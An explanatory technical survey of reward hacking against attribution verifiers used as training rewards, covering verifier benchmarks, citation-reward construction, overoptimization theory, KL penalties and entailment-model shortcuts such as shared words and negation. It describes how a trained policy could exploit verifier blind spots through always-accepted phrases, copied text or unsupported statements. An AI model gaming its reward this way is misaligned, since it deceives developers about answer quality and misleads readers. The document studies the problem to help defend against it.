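# How language models exploit the blind spots of attribution verifiers used as rewards

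## What an attribution verifier checks and how its verdict becomes a reward

An attribution verifier is a model that decides whether a source supports a statement. Early specialized verifiers mostly checked summaries against the original articles. Researchers later used verifiers to grade systems that answer questions with citations, since human grading is expensive and hard to reproduce. Developers now also use them in training. A language model (the policy) writes answers, the verifier scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to write answers like those that scored high. The policy can raise its score by grounding its answers better, by writing unsupported statements that the verifier accepts, or by writing supported statements that are useless to readers.

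Attribution is the relation between a statement and a source that supports it, whether or not the statement is true. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a source supports a statement if an ordinary reader would agree that the statement is true according to the source. A source with a wrong date therefore supports a statement that repeats that date, while a true statement fails the test if the source never mentions the matter.

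Most verifiers take their task from natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier reads one text, the premise, and decides whether it implies a second text, the hypothesis. A verifier treats the source as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. For example, an invented source might read, "Workers finished the Harwick lighthouse in 1874. In 1932 the harbour board replaced its oil lamp with an electric one." The statement "The Harwick lighthouse once had an oil lamp" follows from the source, so its label is entailment. "Workers finished the Harwick lighthouse in 1901" conflicts with the source, so its label is contradiction. "The Harwick lighthouse is 30 metres tall" is labelled neutral, because the source doesn't give the lighthouse's height.

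Attribution needs only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) merged contradiction and neutral into "unsupported", and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) did the same when pooling 14 benchmarks. People can still disagree about which label applies. For example, an article that mentions the "Red Devils" supports a statement about United only for readers who know that both names can mean Manchester United. Seo and colleagues judged 159 of their 1,749 test items ambiguous in ways like this and found wrong labels on another 117.

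### Trained checkers and language-model judges

One family of verifiers consists of classifiers trained for the task. An early one that later work often reuses comes from TRUE, a 2022 study by Honovich and colleagues. It is an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning the T5-XXL language model on NLI datasets. It reads a premise and a hypothesis and generates "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "0" otherwise. AlignScore is far smaller, with 355 million parameters, and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

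Tang, Laban and Durrett built MiniCheck to address two faults in such checkers, which did not consider every fact in a sentence and reasoned poorly across several sentences of a source. They had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact of a statement follows only from two sentences taken together, then rewrite each document without one of the two sentences, which removes the support but changes little else. They trained their best model, which has 770 million parameters, on 14,000 synthetic examples of this sort and 21,000 ordinary NLI examples. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported".

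The other family is the language-model judge, a general model that receives instructions instead of special training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) publishes its prompts. The judge receives the statement, the web address and the text of the page. It is told to check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates appear on the page, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. It returns 1 or 0 with a written rationale, giving a 0 if the page either omits or contradicts a fact.

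The table gives verifiers' scores on two versions of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled statements as supported or not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. Macro-F1 is the average of the verifier's F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines how often the verifier is right when it assigns the label with the share of that label's items that it finds. The 2025 test uses corrected labels and adds a set of multi-step problems, so the columns cannot be compared with each other.

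| Verifier | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (Tang, Laban and Durrett) | Macro-F1 (Si and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE's T5-XXL | 11 billion | 61.0 | – |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7 | – |
| MiniCheck, larger version | 7 billion | – | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | – | 86.4 |
| GPT-4 as judge | not public | 75.3 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | not public | – | 76.1 |
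| GPT-5.2 as judge | not public | – | 86.1 |

The FaithLens figure comes from the model's developers. Small differences in such tables also deserve little weight, because label errors can reverse them. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. It is also unsettled which family of verifiers is better. For summaries, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that a judge beat a strong NLI baseline, but leaves open whether judges have caught up with dedicated checkers.

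Judges did worse in a 2026 study by Leung and colleagues, who generated a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its cited statements. Eight judges assessed 624 pairs of statement and source, and their verdicts were compared with labels that a person had reviewed. Only 18.4% of the pairs were truly supported. The judges' F1 scores for the label "supported" ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. This score drops when a judge rejects a supported pair or accepts an unsupported one. The confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish any judge from the rest.

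Cost often determines which verifier is used. Checking the 13,000 items of the 2024 test cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. Training requires a verdict on every statement in every answer the policy generates, and Seo and colleagues considered large models impractical for this. The verifier used in training may therefore be weaker than the best one available.

### From verdict to reward

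The learning algorithm needs one number for a whole answer, but the verifier judges one statement at a time. The program therefore usually splits the answer into statements, commonly at sentence boundaries, pairs each with the source it cites, and averages the verifier's scores for the pairs. If the verdicts are yes or no, this average is the support rate, the share of the answer's statements that the verifier accepts.

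In *RSAT*, for example, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and to cite table cells at each step of the reasoning. For every step, their program joins the values of the cited cells into one string, and an entailment model estimates the probability that this string implies the step's text. A step without citations scores 0. The faithfulness reward is the mean of the step scores, so an answer with four steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 receives 0.45. The program then adds weighted rewards for a correct answer, for citing cells that exist and for citing few cells, and subtracts 1 point if the output breaks the required format. The same entailment model supplied both the reward and the main evaluation score, a circularity the researchers acknowledge. A verifier not used in training would have given a more independent evaluation.

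*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the benchmark from which the most common formal measures of citation quality come. Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be the verdict of TRUE's entailment model, 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, and let C be the set of passages that the statement s cites.

- **Citation recall** of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all passages of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.
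- **Citation precision** belongs to each single citation c. A citation is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages of C joined together, s) = 1. In words, it cannot support the statement alone and the rest do not need it. A citation has precision 1 if the statement's recall is 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

When three cited passages jointly support a statement, a passage scores 0 if it does not support the statement alone and the other two suffice without it. Two passages that each support the statement alone both score 1, because Gao and colleagues did not want to punish a writer for giving a second good source. Every quantity in these definitions comes from φ, so errors in the entailment model carry over into both measures. Neither measure depends on the question being answered.

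Once each answer has a reward, the algorithm updates the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has become a common choice, partly because it doesn't need the second network that older methods train to predict rewards. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's runs. Each answer i receives an advantage Aᵢ, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep each step small, GRPO computes the ratio wᵢ of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximizes the smaller of wᵢAᵢ and the same product with wᵢ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. An answer's reward matters only relative to the rest of its group. For example,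 four answers with support rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4, so the update favours the last, disfavours the first and is neutral on the middle two.

The reward alone does not limit how far the policy can move from the model it started as. The KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) discourages that movement. GRPO subtracts this divergence, times a constant β, from the quantity it maximizes. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a different algorithm and put the penalty into the reward itself. At the end of a summary, the policy receives (1 − α) times the log-probability that TRUE's model assigns to "1". At every word, it also receives α times the logarithm of the starting model's probability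 for that word divided by its own. This term is negative when the policy gives the word a higher probability than the starting model does. They tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and wanted the penalty to stop the policy from forgetting how to summarize. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it penalizes a change that improves grounding as much as an equally large change that fools the verifier.

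### False acceptance and incomplete reward

A false acceptance is a verdict of "supported" for a statement that the source does not support. Tang, Laban and Durrett give an example in which the source is an interview about airline delays. One speaker reports that some airlines will blame the weather and labour problems as outside their control. Another replies that he understands about the weather, but that labour is the airlines' own business. A summary states that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". The source supports three of the four facts in that sentence but not the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather, so a verifier that passes the sentence has made a false acceptance.

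When answers are compared within a group, one such error can affect what the model learns. Suppose the answer with a support rate of 0.6 has five statements, and the verifier accepts three of them, one wrongly. Its true support rate is 0.4, the same as that of the two middle answers. The mistaken verdict alone makes it the highest-scoring answer in its group, and the update reinforces everything in it, including the unsupported statement.

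A reward can be incomplete even when every verdict is right. If a user asks how tall the Harwick lighthouse is, and the policy replies, with a citation, that workers finished it in 1874, the support rate can be a perfect 1 even though the reply doesn't give the height. Gao and colleagues found that an answer that copies the top search result and cites it earns almost perfect citation scores. ALCE counters this by measuring fluency and correctness separately, but a reward built on citation scores alone would lack those checks.

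A milder case needs no training. Gao and colleagues drew four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised average citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8, and human raters agreed that the citations had improved. But the answers did not cover more of the question. The share of the expected short answers that appeared in the text went from 40.4 to 40.2.

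A more accurate verifier reduces false acceptances but doesn't fix an incomplete reward. In the lighthouse example, the verdict on the completion date was already correct.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

A verifier's F1 score doesn't show whether it errs more by accepting unsupported pairs or by rejecting supported ones. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores, 0.671 and 0.649, but their published miss rates show that GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported pairs and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. With 115 supported and 509 unsupported pairs, these figures imply about 71 false acceptances for GPT-5.4-mini and about 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy rewarded by GPT-5.4-mini would thus have many more false acceptances to exploit, despite the similar F1 scores.

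Leung and colleagues see excessive strictness as the dominant fault and advise developers to work on it first. The judges rejected most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly all negations. But three of the eight judges wrongly accepted more pairs than they wrongly rejected. The researchers also took the planted errors from a fixed list of 19 editing strategies. They did not choose errors because a judge had let them through, or train a policy against the judges.

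A verifier's accuracy can vary across datasets even when no model is being trained against it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measured how often a verifier scores a randomly chosen supported statement above an unsupported one, where chance is 0.5. One off-the-shelf entailment model reached 0.90 on a set of short answers, 0.53 on a set of long answers and 0.80 on another long-form set. Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge was more consistent, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on four sets, though 15% of its outputs contained no usable score. If a change of dataset can take a verifier from 0.90 to nearly chance, a policy that changes how it writes might do the same.

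Benchmarks can also leave out the kinds of text that a policy might learn to write. Before testing, Seo and colleagues discarded statements that no one could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. They also removed statements that nearly repeat the source. Both filters make sense for comparing verifiers, but a policy in training can write vague sentences and near-copies, and a score on the filtered set doesn't show how a verifier handles either.

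A verifier's accuracy on a test set may not hold during training, because training changes the mix of statements it checks. Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsupported statements, and ten of them share a phrase that the verifier always accepts. Those ten add one percentage point to its false acceptance rate, so it may still rank first on the leaderboard. But a policy that learns to use the phrase in every sentence would have a support rate of 100%, even on text that no source supports. Continued training can then lead to overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

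A policy may never learn to exploit a weakness that exists in the verifier. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, so it can't reinforce a phrase that appears in none of the policy's eight attempts, and the KL penalty discourages unusual phrasing. Better grounding also raises the score, and may be easier to learn than the exploit.

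## Theory: what optimization does to a verifier that makes mistakes

The harm from a verifier's mistakes depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. Most of the theory concerns reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Attribution verifiers differ because developers usually take them ready-made instead of fitting them to the policy's own answers, and because their scores have an upper limit.

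### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy optimizes an imperfect reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

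The experiments used two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the kept answers follow a new distribution. In reinforcement learning, the weights change. For both methods, the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

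Let d be the square root of this divergence. The gold reward R followed two curves:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is measured relative to the starting model, so R(0) = 0. The constant a governs the early gain, and b governs how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both come from fitting the data, and their values differ between the two methods. The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at a²/(4b). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than the starting model's. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5 and the gain would be gone at d = 5. The second curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

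The researchers chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The exact form of the second curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements of which answer wins replace the gold score. But a plain quadratic in d fitted those data about equally well.

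Gao, Schulman and Hilton link a and b to different kinds of error. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent random noise, part of the optimization selects for lucky noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score but doesn't fall. They attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and acted like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

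Only part of this applies to a verifier such as MiniCheck, which was not fitted to the gold labels. The values of a and b don't transfer, nor do their trends with model size. Even the early rise in quality isn't guaranteed, because such a verifier may misjudge the policy's answers from the start. The distinction between noise and unfamiliar kinds of answer does transfer. So does the basic design of the experiment, because a fall in quality shows up only if something other than the training reward scores the answers.

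The best-of-n formula also needs a correction because it assumes that no two answers tie, whereas most answers tie under a 0/1 verdict. If the verifier accepts a share A of the starting model's answers and ties are broken at random, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/A) for any n. With A = 0.58, that limit is 0.54 nats.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. In its model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with M labelled comparisons and a divergence of at most K can gain at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further divergence brings no gain and risks overoptimization.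 Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

The experiments testing the dependence on M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The experiments also selected and reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy. A ready-made verifier has no comparable M for the policy's own answers, so the rule can't be used to decide how far to optimize against it.

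### The best policy under a 0/1 verdict

With a KL penalty, the best possible policy can be written down exactly. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximize its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where y is an answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R and inserting it into the objective gives β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

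Suppose each answer contains a single statement and the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, 0 or 1. Before normalization, optimization multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β) and leaves that of every rejected answer unchanged. Two accepted answers therefore keep their relative probabilities, even if the source supports only one of them. For any one prompt, the unsupported share among accepted answers stays the same as under the starting model. The penalty affects only how much probability the rejected answers keep.

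A hypothetical example shows how much the starting model matters. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of supported answers and 10% of unsupported ones.

- **Easy prompt:** The source supports 60% of the starting model's answers. The verifier accepts 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all answers rightly and 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% wrongly. The unsupported share among accepted answers is 4/58, or 6.9%.
- **Hard prompt:** The source supports 5% of the answers. The verifier accepts 4.5% of all answers rightly and 9.5% wrongly, so 9.5/14, or 67.9%, of the accepted answers are unsupported.

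The table shows the unsupported share among all answers, accepted or not, as the penalty weakens.

| β | Factor for accepted answers | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 40.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| Towards 0 | No limit | 6.9% | 67.9% |

Stronger optimization improves the answers to both prompts, and the improvement never reverses. This example is an exception to the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that aggressive optimization against an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality. The verifier is the same for both prompts, and the results differ only because the starting model is much weaker on one of them.

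The same limit applies to resampling, where a model generates new answers until one passes the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed unit tests and checked them with much more extensive tests. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those that passed the unit tests. Extra attempts on the same problem can't lower that share.

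The error rate among accepted answers can still rise when several prompts are combined. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. At the start, few of the accepted answers come from hard prompts, and 13.5/72, or 18.8%, of all accepted answers are unsupported. As the penalty approaches zero, the two kinds of prompt come to contribute equally, and the figure rises to 37.4%. A developer who inspects only accepted answers would see the error rate double, although the rate for each prompt stayed constant and the answers as a whole improved. Similarly, Stroebl and colleagues found that additional attempts mostly solve harder problems, where a pass is more often false. When they assigned a negative value to each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing.

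### Graded scores

The unsupported share among accepted answers stays constant only if all accepted answers earn the same reward. Many verifiers return a probability, so one accepted answer can score 0.99 and another 0.9. Averaging over sentences also produces a graded reward. Suppose a one-sentence answer scores 1 because its sentence is accepted, and a ten-sentence answer scores 0.9 because nine of its sentences are accepted. At β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the shorter answer's initial probability by a factor 2.7 times as large as the longer answer's.

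Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for such effects. Take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, and let q be the share of the starting model's answers that have it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) over the answers with the trait, and m₀ the average over those without it. Under the best policy, the share with the trait changes by

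q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

The trait therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under a strong penalty, this means comparing average rewards. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change.

That can happen with an excellent verifier. In another constructed example, half of the starting model's answers are supported, and all of these score 0.8. Of the unsupported answers, 99% score 0.2 and 1% score 1. The verifier ranks a randomly chosen supported answer above an unsupported one 99% of the time, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with actual support. At β = 0.1, the unsupported share falls from 50% to 7.1%, but at β = 0.04 it is 59.7%. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, because only unsupported answers get the top score. Quality therefore rises and then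 falls as β decreases, as in the overoptimization curves, although the verifier never changes and no score exceeds 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The theorem covers any trait that correlates with the reward, although the experiment didn't involve attribution.

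It also covers traits that the verifier judges correctly, so it describes incomplete rewards as well as false acceptances. Copying is one such trait. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the support rate rises with the share of copied sentences when the reliability of the other sentences stays fixed.

The theory also suggests a correction. Whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, the program can subtract β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer with the trait. This keeps the trait at its starting frequency and otherwise changes the best policy as little as possible. In the example with β = 0.04, deducting only 0.016 from each unsupported answer's reward would return the share of such answers to 50%. The correction only works if the program can detect the trait. Comparing word sequences can reveal copied text, but a detector of unsupported statements would itself be a better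 verifier. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a policy trained against a detector may exploit the detector's errors.

### Finite samples and shared parameters

The formula for the best policy treats every possible answer as available, but training uses only a few samples. On the hard prompt above, a group of eight answers has a 30% chance of containing no accepted answer. All eight advantages are then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A rightly accepted answer appears in 31% of groups and a wrongly accepted one in 55%, so wrongly accepted answers are often the only ones the update can reinforce.

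Small samples can also miss an exploit. In the example with graded scores, the unsupported answers that earn a perfect score make up 0.5% of all answers. They appear in only 3.9% of groups of eight, so most updates just favour supported answers over ordinary unsupported ones. The model may never learn the exploit in a short run, but a few occurrences may be enough in a long one, because each receives a large advantage.

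Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how GRPO behaves over time when the verifier makes errors. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let J be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Without a KL penalty, and with sampling noise averaged out, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the verifier's errors only slow the process down. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. In experiments with a model of 3 billion parameters on Python tasks, the researchers corrupted the rewards artificially, and training switched from improving the model to damaging it near J = 0.

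The verifier in the constructed example has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under Rad and colleagues' model, unsupported answers should therefore disappear, but the best policy under a KL penalty leaves 6.9% of them on the easy prompt and 67.9% on the hard one. The results differ because they assume different kinds of error. In Rad and colleagues' model, the verifier errs at random each time, so a wrong answer that passes once will usually fail the next time. A trained classifier returns the same verdict whenever it reads the same text, so a falsely accepted answer earns the same full reward as a supported one every time.

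Fixed errors are thus the more realistic assumption for entailment models. A language-model judge whose output varies from run to run falls somewhere between fixed and random errors, but its errors may not average out, because such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025).

The dynamics and the formula also treat equally rewarded answers differently. Under the KL penalty, these answers keep their proportions, but in Rad and colleagues' model, the kind of correct answer that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. If the verdicts are fixed, the same should happen among all the answers the verifier accepts. On a hard prompt, an unsupported answer could then crowd out the rest if it was the most common accepted answer at the start.

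The best policy also sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, which a real network can't do because all prompts share one set of parameters. If a phrase helps answers get accepted on some prompts, the update can make it more likely on others where the starting model almost never used it. Good habits can spread too. A policy that learns to check its sources on easy prompts may write supported answers to hard ones more often, which would lower the 67.9% in the example. The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier machine learning work in which bias amplification varied with model capacity, training set size and training length.

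### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can ever be safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where the first scores strictly higher on the proxy and the second scores strictly higher on the true reward. In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although it earns 1 point of true reward instead of 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

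Whether a reward is hackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose a verifier accepts every supported statement and a few unsupported ones. If each policy always writes the same single statement, the verifier's scores and the true support rates never rank two policies in opposite orders. They can do so if policies can mix statements. One policy might always write an unsupported statement that the verifier accepts, which gives it a score of 1 and a true support rate of 0. Another might write a supported statement half the time and a rejected, unsupported one otherwise, which gives it 0.5 on both measures. The first policy has the higher score and the second has the higher true support rate, so the reward is hackable.

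Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Almost any verifier that makes mistakes is therefore hackable. But a verifier counts as hackable if it scores even one policy above a better one, whether or not training would move from the better policy to the worse, so the definition is too strict to separate a good verifier from a poor one.

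*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's answers, and optimizing it must yield a policy with a lower true reward than the starting model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Of the two constructed verifiers, the graded one, with its correlation of 0.98, causes reward hacking once the penalty is weak enough. The 0/1 verifier does not, even on the hard prompt, because the unsupported share falls from 95% to 67.9%. By this definition, an optimized policy can therefore write mostly unsupported answers without having hacked the reward.

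### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can fail completely. The result depends on how often extremely high rewards occur. A reward X has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

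If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target average reward and any limit on divergence from the starting model, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above some large threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The resulting divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)), where X is the starting model's reward, and under a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy almost always behaves like the starting model, but on rare occasions it writes an answer with an enormous reward. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can hardly have improved it, so the added reward comes almost entirely from the verifier's errors.

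The theorem doesn't apply to a score with an upper limit. A probability or a support rate never exceeds 1, so P(X > x) is zero for every x above 1, and so is the product in the definition. The logarithm of a probability, which Roit and colleagues used as a reward, has no lower limit but never exceeds 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the definition concerns only the upper tail. Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem.

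An exception could arise if a developer used the classifier's raw log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward, since these have no upper limit in principle. A network with limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its log-odds do have a maximum. But Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. They also warn that capping a reward can do harm when the true goal has extreme values, such as a stock trader's profits. A cap loses little here because a single statement is either supported or not.

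When the reward is bounded, the policy's divergence from the starting model limits how much it can gain from exploits. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a divergence of K can raise the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most √(K/2). The same limit applies to any rise in the unsupported share. Switching entirely to a kind of answer with starting probability q requires a divergence of at least log(1/q), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million exploit. If the exploit raises the support rate from 0.6 to 1, switching gives a higher penalized reward than staying at the starting model only when β is below 0.4/13.8, or about 0.029. For an exploit that already appears in 1% of answers, the threshold is 0.087.

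These thresholds don't apply directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, GRPO multiplies reward differences by ten, which has roughly the same effect as making β ten times smaller. A penalty with a large β can therefore be weak when a group's answers get nearly the same scores.

Whether the reward is a probability or its logarithm also matters. Roit and colleagues' objective puts weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the log-probability, so the best policy is proportional to π₀ · p^((1−α)/α), where p is the verifier's probability of entailment. The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. With the larger exponent, the factor multiplying a summary's original probability is 2.4 times as large for p = 0.99 as for p = 0.9, and about 470 times as large as for p = 0.5. The logarithm mainly punishes low scores, but it still favours the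 highest-scoring answers.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, because answers with large errors may have features that make them bad.

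For an attribution verifier, that dependence follows from the definitions. Let the truth be 1 for a supported statement and 0 for an unsupported one, and let the error be the score minus the truth. The error can then be positive only for an unsupported statement and negative only for a supported one. So neither the reassuring theorem nor the alarming one applies to verifiers. What a policy learns depends on which unsupported statements score highest and how often the policy writes them.

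## Tests of entailment models: shared words, negation, quantifiers and numbers

Researchers test which unsupported statements a verifier accepts by changing one detail in a supported statement so that it is no longer supported, then checking whether the verdict changes. They also reword statements without changing their meaning and check whether the verdict stays the same, as it should.

The examples below make four such changes to one invented source sentence: "The inspector told the harbour board that some of the 40 lamps had failed and that the keeper had not replaced them." The source supports none of the altered claims.

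| Change | Altered claim | Words also in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The harbour board told the inspector that some of the 40 lamps had failed and that the keeper had not replaced them. | 22 of 22 |
| Dropped "not" | The inspector told the harbour board that some of the 40 lamps had failed and that the keeper had replaced them. | 21 of 21 |
| "Some" to "all" | The inspector told the harbour board that all of the 40 lamps had failed and that the keeper had not replaced them. | 21 of 22 |
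| Changed figure | The inspector told the harbour board that some of the 60 lamps had failed and that the keeper had not replaced them. | 21 of 22 |

A verifier that mostly counts shared words would accept all four.

### Shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment models rely on shared words in three ways. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model accepts a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. Under the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. The researchers built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which each heuristic gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs.

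They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic and generated 1,000 pairs from each, 30,000 in all. Every noun was a plausible subject or object for every verb, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. The table shows one misleading pair for each heuristic and the accuracy of BERT, the strongest of the four models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT on entailed pairs | BERT on non-entailed pairs |
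|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

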